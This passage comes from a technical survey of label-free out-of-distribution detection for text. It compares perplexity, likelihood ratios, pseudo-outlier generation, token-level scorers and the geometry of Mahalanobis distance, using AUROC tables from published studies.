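Wu and colleagues expect the two models to fail for different reasons. The fine-tuned model may have read text like the outliers during pretraining, the concern that led Manolache and colleagues to avoid pretraining in DATE. The model trained from scratch avoids this problem but has learned language only from the in-distribution texts. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes its representation of those texts less compact, so some outliers fall among them.

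Their remedy is knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is the fine-tuned GPT-2. The student starts from random weights and reads only ID text, but at each position it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<i}),\; p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

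Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The paper has a minus sign in front of the sum, which must be a misprint because it would reward the student for disagreeing with the teacher. After "move money to my", ordinary training rewards only the word that follows, perhaps "savings". The teacher might also give "checking" a high probability, so the student learns from a single example that both words are normal.

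A second loss does the same for the intermediate layers. For each token, it pulls the student's vectors in layers 3 to 9 towards the two most similar vectors among the teacher's layers. After training, only the student is needed, and its next-word loss is the anomaly score.

The table gives AUROC for some of the tests. ROSTD is a set of 4,590 requests that annotators wrote to fall outside the abilities of a virtual assistant for tasks such as setting alarms and checking the weather. It comes from *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019). The DATE column gives results from new runs by Wu and colleagues.

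| Normal data | DATE | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | GPT-2 from scratch | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150: all intents | 83.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| ROSTD: all intents | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| SST: film reviews | 82.2 | 92.7 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Newsgroups: computing | 92.0 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Newsgroups: recreation | 83.1 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| Newsgroups: science | 66.3 | 63.2 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
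| AG News: business | 89.5 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| AG News: science and technology | 83.9 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

The model trained from scratch beats the fine-tuned one in every row, by 11 points on recreation. Pretraining also hurt in an ablation on SST, where the student's AUROC fell from 98.0% to 94.1% when it started from GPT-2's pretrained weights instead of random ones. These results support Manolache and colleagues' argument against pretraining for scores based on prediction errors.

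These results also help with the confound in Mai and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scores below DATE on all five single topics but clearly above it on CLINC150, which pools 150 intents. This agrees with their finding that fine-tuned models lead by the most when the normal data are varied. Pretraining can't be the main reason for the CLINC150 result, because GPT-2 trained from scratch also scores more than eight points above DATE there, so next-word loss itself seems to suit varied normal data better than DATE's score does.

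Distillation improves results less than the choice of starting weights does. The student's lead over the model trained from scratch ranges from almost nothing on ROSTD to 2.3 points on recreation. Without the loss on inner layers, the student scored 97.1% on SST, only half a point above the model trained from scratch, whose results varied by about that much between runs.

The student was also slightly behind MDF with masked-word fine-tuning on parts of AG News, scoring 85.1% against 85.9% on science and technology, for example. Wu and colleagues suspect that article length is responsible, since it varies much more in AG News than in their other datasets and makes perplexity fluctuate. Dividing by length removes the bias towards short texts, but their scores are still less reliable because an average over a few words is noisier than an average over many.

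### Changes of style and changes of topic

Arora and colleagues investigated the kinds of outliers that perplexity detects. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which help determine its label, and background features such as genre and style, which do not. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, because words of praise and criticism stay much the same. A text from a class missing from the training data shows a semantic shift, like the semantic anomalies of Mai and colleagues.

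They compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the labels. Four of their 14 tests give a sense of the results:

| Normal data | Outliers | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five HuffPost news topics | 36 other HuffPost topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
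| SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 |

Perplexity did better than MSP in 11 of the 12 tests with a background shift and worse in both tests with a semantic shift. If semantic and background features are independent, the probability of a text is the product of a semantic factor and a background factor. The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when a classifier compares labels, and a change of style barely affects MSP. Perplexity includes both factors, so it detects a change of style easily. But it averages over all the words in a text, and when only the topic changes, the few words that reveal the change have little effect on the average.

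The semantic tests compare perplexity with a classifier that has labels, so they don't show that perplexity is worse than other label-free scores at detecting new topics. But they suggest that a high AUROC on far-OOD text, where the style usually changes too, is a poor guide to how well perplexity will detect a new topic in familiar prose.

### Outliers that are easy to predict

Some outliers have a lower loss than normal text. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of sentences from a reasoning dataset, then tested whether its loss could detect altered pairs. When the alteration added "and true is true" five times, the AUROC was 19.6%, far below chance, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. In another set, the second sentence repeated the first with one word changed to its opposite, and the AUROC was 4.5%. Someone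 could get a strange message past a perplexity detector by padding it with repetition.

AI-written text causes a similar problem. In the benchmark *Detecting the Machine* (2026), it had systematically lower perplexity than human writing under GPT-2 and related models, so the benchmark's detectors flag low perplexity. Wu and colleagues kept the usual rule of flagging high perplexity, but trained their student on ChatGPT's answers to questions and treated human answers as the outliers. Their AUROC was 99.8%, compared with 75.8% for DATE. A detector trained on human answers would have a harder task, since its outliers would be the more predictable texts.

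### Comparing two models: likelihood ratios

A language model's loss also reflects how common a text's wording is in general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of the language model OLMo correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in its pretraining data. The loss can therefore be low for an outlier made of common phrases and high for a normal text with a rare name.

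A likelihood ratio corrects for this with a second model, the background model, which represents text in general:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

For the assistant that sets alarms, the ID model might give "alarm" a probability of 0.3 and the background model might give it 0.003, which lowers the anomaly score by 4.6. The word "the" does not change the score if both models give it a probability of 0.4.

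*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this correction. In one image test, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 9.5% with likelihood alone and 93.1% with the ratio. Gangal and colleagues applied the method to text. Their background model is a small language model trained on the same ID sentences with half the words replaced by random ones, so it should learn surface patterns but little about what the assistant does.

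The benefit depended on the dataset. On SNIPS, a set of assistant requests with some intents held out as outliers, the ratio raised AUROC from 81.7% to between 90.0% and 94.0%, depending on how Gangal and colleagues drew the random words. On ROSTD, the AUROC was 95.4% without the background model and 93.6%, 94.7% or 96.4% with it. They write that the ratio always beat the plain likelihood, but two of the three versions on ROSTD had slightly lower AUROCs.

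#### Large models as the background

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained large model as the background model and a copy fine-tuned on ID text as the ID model. Anyone who has fine-tuned a published model already has both. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B. For the last three rows, the detector was trained only on legitimate messages.

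| Normal data | Outliers | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST film reviews | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| ROSTD | Out-of-domain requests | 96.0 | 99.4 |
| SNIPS | Two held-out intents | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope queries | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Enron email | Spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Text messages | Spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The table probably overstates the benefit of the ratio. The plain likelihood is summed over tokens, so newsgroup posts look improbable simply because they are long. Perplexity averages over tokens and would have corrected for much of this. The paper's notation also indicates that the plain likelihood comes from the model before fine-tuning. If so, part of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, not the ratio.

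The ratio did worse on text messages because spammers misspell words on purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pretrained model is a good background only for outliers written in ordinary language. A misspelling is improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels out the feature that identifies the spam. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did even worse, at 81.0%.

On CLINC150, the ratio from Llama 2 matched the 91.7% that Wu and colleagues got from a GPT-2 about a fiftieth of the size, trained from scratch on the queries alone. The two studies may have used different test sets, but a large pretrained model evidently isn't necessary for this task. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a method that uses the intent labels reached 98.2%, so both label-free scores could improve considerably.

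The ratio can also fail on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to use a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics to separate mathematics problems from general reading-comprehension questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4%. A mathematics model tends to respond to other questions with pointless calculations, so they then had the model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer. This raised the AUROC to 63.8%, or 73.9% when they computed the probability of the answer given the question. With a legal model, computing the probability this way lowered the AUROC from 90.8% to 39.2%, which is worse than chance.

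## Artificial outliers made by data augmentation

Gangal and colleagues trained their background model on ID sentences with half the words replaced. Altered text can also be used more directly, by training a classifier to distinguish it from ID text. These artificial negative examples are called pseudo-outliers.

How well artificial outliers work depends on how the text is altered. Suppose a bank's support bot often gets the query "how do I freeze my account", and someone makes three pseudo-outliers by changing one word each time. "How do I block my account" is the same request, so it is still in scope. "How do I freeze my soup" is out of scope. "How do I close my account" is out of scope only if the bot can't close accounts.

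Choosing an alteration means guessing what future outliers will look like. A detector trained to reject all three altered queries would also reject requests from customers who say "block". If it were trained only on queries like the soup question, nothing in its training would lead it to reject a request to close an account, even if the bot can't handle it.

The best possible classifier compares how likely a text is among the pseudo-outliers with how likely it is among normal texts, as DATE's discriminator does for single words. If a real outlier would almost never appear in either group, such as a baseball question when all the pseudo-outliers are about cooking, the training data don't determine its classification, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

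Lang and colleagues list four sources of pseudo-outliers: distorted phrases, mixed features, generative networks and text from other domains. They classify all four under methods that need in-distribution labels, but in most cases only part of the method uses them.

### Generating text on another topic

*PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) generates pseudo-outliers with GPT-2. It starts from the first two words of an ID text, such as "This article" from a post about Unix software, then steers GPT-2 towards words from another topic, such as "atom", "biology" and "climate", without retraining the model. In the paper's example, the generated text begins like the computing post but goes on to discuss climate change.

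Some of the generated texts are too far from the ID texts to help much in training the detector, so a filter removes them. The filter computes the centre of the ID texts' BERT embeddings and the distance $d$ within which 95% of them lie, then keeps only the generated texts whose distance from the centre is between $d$ and $d + 10$. Rawat and colleagues tried several widths for this band and chose the one with the best OOD detection, so the choice relied on labelled outliers.

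They then train a classifier on the ID labels, with an extra loss term that pushes its predicted probabilities for generated texts towards a uniform distribution. The anomaly score is the usual MSP.

They tested this on 20 Newsgroups, with computing, sports or politics as ID data and one of the other two as outliers. Plain MSP averaged 64% AUROC over the six pairings. Adding the flattening term with real posts about science and religion as negatives raised this to 87%, and using generated text instead raised it to 90%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding off-topic text, whether real or generated. The last three points may come from the filter rather than the generator, since Rawat and colleagues describe filtering only the generated text.

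One of their failures shows that this kind of training can make a classifier more confident on an outlier. A post about removing the springs from a truck contained an email address with "apple" and "com" in it. The computing classifier gave it a maximum probability of 65% before any training on outliers, 84% after training on real ones and 98% after training on generated ones. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the two computing words caused the error. The classifier would have had no negatives from which to learn that a post can contain such words and still be off topic.

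The generator and the filter need no class labels, so a label-free version could train a binary classifier to distinguish ID texts from generated ones. It would still need steering words, which Rawat and colleagues took from out-of-domain data.

#### Pseudo-outliers written by large models

With a newer language model, a prompt can replace the word list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a large model writes the pseudo-outliers, and the detector trains on these and ID data, so no outliers have to be collected. The applications include detecting toxic text and misaligned outputs from other language models. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to data points linked in a network. Even a small number of pseudo-outliers improved detection significantly on one dataset.

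A prompt can describe outliers more precisely than a list of words can. For example, a prompt for banking requests that a particular bot doesn't support would cover "how do I close my account". But whoever writes the prompt is still guessing what users will ask.

If people wrote all the normal texts and a language model wrote all the negatives, the detector could learn to separate them by writing style and then accept outliers written by people. Having the same model write some of the normal texts would make this shortcut less useful.

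### Multiplying a few known outliers

Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, start from real outliers. Their method needs a seed set of labelled out-of-scope dialogues equal to 1% of the in-scope training data. For STAR, a collection of multi-turn conversations with a task assistant, that is about 220 examples. GOLD multiplies them in three steps:

1. **Match.** Take the last user message of a seed dialogue and find similar messages in outside data, such as questions from Quora or casual chat. For example, "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?" retrieves "Will it rain that day?"
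2. **Swap.** Replace a random user message in the seed dialogue with the match, leaving the assistant's messages alone.
3. **Vote.** Show the new dialogue to three existing detectors and keep it if at least two consider it out of scope.

The main experiments generate 24 new dialogues from each seed, then train an ordinary two-way classifier on the in-scope data, the seeds and the new dialogues.

The table gives AUROC on STAR, FLOW (conversations with a calendar assistant) and ROSTD. The rows for GOLD differ in how the method finds matches.

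| Detector | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven existing detectors | 80.0 | 72.2 | 98.2 |
| GOLD: random matches | 85.3 | 76.9 | 99.8 |
| GOLD: matches from a paraphrase model | 85.4 | 77.7 | 99.7 |
| GOLD: matches by GloVe word vectors | 86.8 | 80.2 | 99.9 |
| Classifier trained on all real outliers | 98.7 | 89.3 | 100.0 |

Random matches beat every existing detector on all three datasets, and on STAR they account for 5.3 of GOLD's 6.8-point gain. Part of that gain must come from the seeds, which the existing detectors don't train on. Chen and Yu say that random matches do poorly, and conclude that the new text needs some connection to the seeds. But the paraphrase model, which finds the matches closest in meaning, does little better than random selection. Chen and Yu suspect that near-copies of the seeds lead to overfitting, and recommend making pseudo-outliers as diverse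 as possible.

The ablations on STAR show how much GOLD depends on the real examples. With Quora as the outside source, GOLD scored 38.9%. Halving the seed set and doubling the number of matches, which kept the number of artificial dialogues the same, lowered the score to 19.8%. Without the vote it was 24.9%, partly because some Quora questions are about things the assistant can do. With medical questions as the source, it was 27.2%. (The paper labels these figures AUROC, but they fit its AUPR results.) The best existing detector had an AUPR of 31.8%, so GOLD did worse than that detector after each of these changes.

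GOLD needs labels because it starts from seed outliers, and some of its voters also rely on a classifier trained on intents. The vote is the easiest part to adapt to a label-free setting. Label-free detectors could serve as voters and remove pseudo-outliers that are really normal, such as "how do I block my account". But the vote also removes any genuine outlier that most voters miss.

### Mixing the embeddings of two classes

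A pseudo-outlier doesn't have to be a text. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make theirs by mixing the BERT embeddings $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two queries with different intents:

$$h^{\text{oos}} = \theta\,h_\beta + (1-\theta)\,h_\alpha$$

Each mix uses a value of $\theta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The classifier has $K$ intent classes and one outlier class, and is trained on the real queries, the mixes, and sentences from public datasets of questions and reviews. It needs no threshold because it rejects a query whenever the outlier class has the highest probability.

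#### What a midpoint represents

At $\theta = 0.5$, the mix is halfway between the two queries. Ideally, this point lies in a gap between intents, where no normal query would be, but it may not, for several reasons.

In some of the OC-SVM experiments, a text's embedding is the average of fixed word vectors. "What is my balance" and "move money to savings" have four words each, so the midpoint of their embeddings is exactly the embedding of the two joined together. A customer could normally ask for both at once. BERT's vectors depend on context, so the match isn't exact, but a combined request may still land near the midpoint. A third intent, such as asking how much one can transfer, could also lie between the other two.

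Mixes with $\theta$ near 0 or 1 are riskier still. When $\theta$ is drawn uniformly, one mix in ten takes more than 95% of its value from a single query, so the classifier is trained to treat a near-copy of that query as an outlier. Zhan and colleagues consider such mixes useful because they force the classifier to draw tight boundaries.

Too many mixes can lower accuracy. On a set of banking queries, accuracy stayed about the same over a wide range of quantities but dropped significantly with 5,000 mixes per training batch. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixes fell inside known intents. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since each batch had only 100 real queries and 100 outside sentences, which put about 98% of the examples in the outlier class.

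#### Gaps between classes and the space around them

Zhan and colleagues trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in CLINC150 and treated the other intents and the out-of-scope queries as outliers. The table gives the F1 score for outliers. The baseline applies the local outlier factor to a classifier's features and was the best of the five methods they compared.

| Intents known | Baseline | Outside sentences only | Mixes only | Both |
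|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83.0 | 36.9 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 84.2 | 28.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 83.1 | 48.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Sentences from outside sources work badly as the only pseudo-outliers, because a classifier can learn to reject film reviews, for example, without learning anything about unfamiliar requests. Pseudo-outliers made by mixing examples transfer much better to real outliers, but when 75% of the intents are known, they do worse than a baseline that uses no pseudo-outliers.

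The combination works best, probably because outside sentences can supply examples from regions that mixes can't reach. Every mix lies on a straight line between two ID embeddings, so mixes can fill the gaps between intents but can never lie beyond the outer edge of the ID embeddings as a whole.

The method uses labels to choose two queries with different intents and to train the classifier. Choosing pairs without labels is easy when there are many classes. With 150 equally common intents, two random queries share an intent only 0.7% of the time. With three pooled news topics, a third of random pairs would share a topic, and if the normal data form a single tight class, most midpoints between pairs would probably be normal. A label-free version would also need a two-way classifier instead of the $(K+1)$-way one, and the experiments don't include one.

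Even with labels, the mixing method needs enough data. *Transformer-Based Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhan, 2023) reports that, in a pilot study that included this method, leading intent detectors did worse than random guessing when there were only a few labelled examples per class.

#### DROID: the same outliers with better embeddings

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) makes pseudo-outliers the same way, with mixes and questions from a public dataset, but changes the embeddings. It joins the outputs of two frozen encoders, a general sentence encoder and one first trained on unlabelled text from the target domain by comparing sentences with damaged copies. Only a small network on top is trained on the labels and pseudo-outliers.

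On CLINC150, DROID's F1 scores for outliers were 98.6, 96.5 and 92.5 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known, each about six points above Zhan and colleagues' results. The pseudo-outliers are probably not the reason, because the F1 score on CLINC150 stayed mostly between 95 and 98 when Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of each kind from 10 to 1,000. The encoder mattered more. On banking queries with 25% of the intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a generic one lowered the score from 95.6 to 89.8 with the same number of pseudo-outliers.

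DROID's step of adapting an encoder to unlabelled text requires no intent labels, so it can be used unchanged when there are none. Setting the threshold, however, requires more than ID data. Rashwan and colleagues write that they set it using only ID examples, but their validation set also contains 221 out-of-distribution questions, and they chose the threshold that best separated known from unknown.

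### Injecting anomalies into a one-class objective

The detectors above add pseudo-outliers to a classifier. AI-SVDD, the method of *Anomaly-Injected Deep Support Vector Data Description for Text Outlier Detection*, adds anomalies to the sphere of Deep SVDD instead:

$$\min_{W,\,c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for normal texts and −1 for anomalies, so training pulls normal texts towards the centre $c$ and pushes anomalies away. The squared weights of each layer must sum to one. Without this limit, the network could lower the loss forever by moving the anomalies further out.

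The anomalies also move the centre. Suppose 100 normal texts lie on a line with an average of 0, and eight anomalies lie at 5. The average of all 108 is 0.37, so treating the anomalies as normal texts would shift the centre towards them. AI-SVDD subtracts the anomalies from both the sum and the count, which gives (0 − 40)/(100 − 8) = −0.43 and shifts the centre away from them.

The injected anomalies are real texts with labels, which makes this a supervised method. In one test, the normal data were 9,849 sentences from film reviews and the anomalies came from Wikipedia. The table shows AUROC as the number of injected anomalies rises to 8% of the normal sentences. Deep SVDD was trained on the same data, but with every sentence treated as normal.

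| Anomalies added | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 91.2 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| AI-SVDD | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

With 8% anomalies, AI-SVDD leads by 3.4 points. But someone with labelled anomalies could delete them and train Deep SVDD on the clean sentences, which gives 91.2%. Compared with that, training on almost 800 labelled anomalies adds one point. In another test, with sports headlines as the normal data, AI-SVDD reached 62.7% with 8% anomalies, while the local outlier factor reached 70.8% on clean data.

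Pseudo-outliers could replace the labelled anomalies in this objective, which would make it label-free. The published results give little reason to expect this to work well. Even with real anomalies the gains were small, and those anomalies came from the same sources as the test anomalies, so the experiments don't show whether the method transfers to other kinds of anomalies.

### Artificial tokens

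Like DATE, some newer detectors score each word. TokenCore stores the BERT vectors of words in normal texts and scores a new word by its distance to the nearest stored vector. It uses no pseudo-outliers, but two methods from 2026 add them. Both train only on normal texts, without task labels.

#### SIM

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, start from a weakness of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar vectors to "am" and "is" even where only one is grammatical, so a grammar error can lie very close to normal words. They therefore make pseudo-outliers that are also close to normal words. For a word vector $z$ with $K$ nearest neighbours $z_j$ in the training batch, they compute

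$$r = \sum_{j}(z - z_j), \qquad z' = z + \beta\,\bar d\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}, \qquad \tilde z = \mu + (z'-\mu)\,\frac{\|z-\mu\|}{\|z'-\mu\|}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance to the neighbours, $\beta$ controls the size of the step and $\mu$ is the batch average. The vector moves away from its neighbours, and the last formula then returns it to its original distance from $\mu$. For example, let $\mu$ be (0, 0), $z$ be (3, 0) and its only neighbour be (3, −1). With $\beta = 1$, $z'$ is (3, 1) and the pseudo-outlier $\tilde z$ is about (2.85, 0.95). It is still 3 away from the average, so the detector can't reject it by distance from the centre and has to learn something subtler.

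SIM's network splits each vector into parts and compares them, because a small anomaly may affect only a few dimensions. A text's score is the highest score of any of its words, so one strange word can give the text a high score even if the rest are normal. In the paper's examples, the highest scores went to the string "Kjjjjggjgjytfd" in a text message, the word "Tasteless" in a restaurant review and a wrong "at" in a sentence.

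#### DiFA

*DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudo-outliers a smaller role. It computes two scores for each word from normal text alone. The form score measures how unusual the word's spelling and immediate surroundings are, using the Mahalanobis distance on 16 features such as length, repeated characters and similarity to the neighbouring words. The meaning score is the error a network trained on normal text makes when reconstructing the word's vector, plus the difference between that network's output and the output of a smaller network trained to copy it.

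To put the two scores on one scale, DiFA estimates how rare each would be among normal words. If nine of 9,999 normal words score at least as high, the estimated probability is (1 + 9)/(1 + 9,999) = 0.001, and the evidence is its negative logarithm, 6.9. DiFA uses pseudo-outliers only after this step, to learn how much weight each score should get for a given word. It makes them by altering the spelling of some normal words, replacing the vectors of others, and doing both to a third group.

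#### What they locate, and how well the artificial tokens transfer

The table gives AUROC for finding the anomalous words in three datasets. The two studies got slightly different results for TokenCore, so it appears twice.

| Detector | Gibberish in text messages | Negative words in reviews | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore (SIM study) | 70.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| SIM | 98.4 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
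| TokenCore (DiFA study) | 67.9 | 82.7 | 63.7 |
| DiFA | 99.2 | 89.1 | 87.4 |

SIM and DiFA are both very good at finding gibberish. Grammar errors remain hard to pick out because so few words are wrong. SIM's AUPR on these errors is 5.2% and DiFA's is 11.6%, so most of the words they flag would be correct. For deciding whether a whole text is anomalous, the AUROCs on grammar are closer together, with TokenCore at 64.5% and 65.5% in the two studies, SIM at 70.1% and DiFA at 73.1%.

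In ablations, SIM's performance depended heavily on the kind of pseudo-outlier. When Yan and colleagues used random noise instead of their careful displacement, the AUROC for finding anomalous words fell to 49.4%, 43.2% and 48.7% on the three datasets, no better than chance. The best step size, $\beta$, was small for gibberish and larger for negative words and grammar errors, so someone who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect can't choose it this way. On reviews, SIM is worse than TokenCore at finding the anomalous words, possibly because a word like "Tasteless" already lies far from the normal ones and training on near-normal vectors doesn't help to detect it.

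DiFA's ablations show a milder version of the problem. On grammar errors, the form score alone had an AUROC of 94.4% and an AUPR of 25.1%, while DiFA's learned combination of the form and meaning scores had 87.4% and 11.6%. The meaning score was nearly useless on these errors, with an AUROC of 57.5%, but the weights that Qian and colleagues learned from artificial errors still gave it too much influence. The damage was limited because both scores came from normal text and only the weighting depended on the pseudo-outliers.

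## Why one boundary fails around several topics

A bank's customers write about cards, loans and travel insurance, and a detector without topic labels has to learn all these messages as one group. This seems to hurt some detectors more than others. Mai and colleagues, for example, found that CVDD and DATE trailed fine-tuned language models most when the normal data combined several classes. Part of the problem is geometric and is easiest to see with one-dimensional embeddings.

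### Two topics on a line

Suppose the normal texts are split evenly between two topics, one centred at −5 and the other at +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Together, the texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, of which 1 comes from the spread within each topic and 25 from the distance between the topics' centres and the overall mean.

Almost no normal text lies near 0, which is five standard deviations from the centre of either topic. But a detector that measures Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean gives a text at 0 a distance of 0, the most normal score possible. A text at the centre of either topic gets a less normal score of 5/√26, or 0.98.

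The error depends on which side of a topic the outlier is on. Texts at 8 and 2 are both three standard deviations from the topic at +5. The pooled distance correctly ranks the text at 8 as more anomalous than 99.9% of normal texts, but it ranks the text at 2 as less anomalous than 99.9% of them.

### Which outliers pooling hides

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and pooling may affect only a few of them. Suppose there are $K$ topics with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ within each. Topic $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the texts, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the texts. The pooled covariance matrix is then

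$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

The sum measures how spread out the topic means are. $K$ means span at most $K-1$ directions (two lie on a line, three on a plane), so pooling increases the variance in at most $K-1$ directions and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

To see the effect on the score, rescale the embeddings so that each topic has variance 1 in every direction. This doesn't change any Mahalanobis distance. With $d$ dimensions, the squared pooled distance is

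$$M(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{y_j^2}{1+b_j}+\sum_{j=K}^{d}y_j^2$$

where $y_j$ is the distance of $x$ from the overall mean in direction $j$, and $b_j$ is the variance of the topic means in that direction. In the example on the line, $b_1$ is 25. With three topics and 768 dimensions, the formula shrinks deviations in at most two directions, and the other 766 keep their full weight.

The table gives the calculated AUROC for two equally common topics in 768 dimensions, assuming the embeddings are normally distributed and the detector knows the means and variances exactly. The outliers vary like in-distribution texts except in one direction, where their position is fixed. The unit of distance is the standard deviation within a topic.

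| Position of the outliers | Unscaled distance from overall mean | Pooled Mahalanobis distance | Distance from nearest topic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between topics 10 apart | 32 | 49 | 67 |
| Halfway between topics 20 apart | 4 | 49 | 96 |
| 10 away in an unrelated direction, topics 20 apart | 94 | 96 | 96 |

The first column corresponds to a single sphere around all the normal texts. Outliers halfway between two distant topics are closer to its centre than nearly all normal texts are, so the AUROC is 4%. The pooled Mahalanobis distance does not separate these outliers from normal texts. This error is milder than the one it makes on the line, because the other 767 dimensions contribute most of the total distance. All three scores work well for outliers in a direction unrelated to the difference between the topics.

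The first row also shows that knowing the topics is of limited help. Even a detector with the exact topic means scores only 67%, because five standard deviations in one direction is a small signal compared with the random variation in the other 767.

#### Near-OOD and far-OOD text

This geometry may help explain why detectors do well on far-OOD text and badly on near-OOD text. A film review differs from a banking query in length, punctuation and style. These features probably vary little between banking topics, so the review would still stand out if the topics were pooled. A query with an unfamiliar intent differs from normal queries mainly in what it asks for, which is also how normal queries differ from one another. Xu and colleagues' results with RoBERTa fit this pattern. They were almost perfect on far-OOD text but much weaker on the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150.

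This is an inference, though, and it fits some datasets better than others. Pooling the 150 intents in CLINC150 could inflate the variance in up to 149 directions, which might well include much of what distinguishes a new intent. Pooling three news topics inflates it in only two, so a fourth topic with its own vocabulary should still stand out in a third.

Some evidence also suggests that pooling is not the full explanation. Uppaal and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance from the closest class mean, which should avoid the problem, but with an untuned RoBERTa it was still little better than chance at detecting their held-out news topics.

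#### A test with image features

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, provide more direct evidence, though for images. They used 512-dimensional features from a network trained to classify the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to detect photographs of house numbers, which are far-OOD. Distances from the ten class means gave an AUROC of 93.92%. Distances based on a single mean and covariance matrix for all the images, with no class information, also gave 93.92%.

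Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the features into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. A classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. The first nine therefore contain nearly all the information about class. They write that they chose nine arbitrarily, but ten class means can also span at most nine directions. Dropping these nine components from the pooled distance left the AUROC essentially unchanged, at 93.94%.

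The features that reveal house numbers thus lie almost entirely outside the directions that pooling inflates. *SSD* (2021), another study of images, similarly concludes that the directions with the most variance are the least useful for detecting outliers, and uses this to explain why Mahalanobis distance beats Euclidean distance. These results may not hold for near-OOD outliers, which may differ from the normal data in exactly the directions that separate its classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi's network was also trained on class labels, which push the classes apart along a few directions. An untuned language model may organise topics less neatly.

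### A kernel can draw several boundaries

*Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning* gives a common account of one-class methods. According to *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2024), OC-SVM and SVDD both assume that normal samples cluster around a single prototype. That is a fair description of a sphere drawn directly around the embeddings, but a Gaussian kernel allows more complicated shapes:

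$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The width $s$ controls how quickly the similarity of two texts falls with distance. OC-SVM treats a text as normal if a weighted sum of its similarities to the training texts is high enough.

If half the weight in the example on the line is at −5 and half at +5, a width of 1 gives a text at either centre a total similarity of 0.5 and a text at 0 a total similarity of 0.000004. A threshold of 0.068 would then accept everything within two standard deviations of either centre and reject the space between. With a width of 10, the text at 0 has a similarity of 0.88 and a text at either centre has 0.80, so the text in the gap ranks as more normal than the texts at the centres. This happens at any width above about 4.5.

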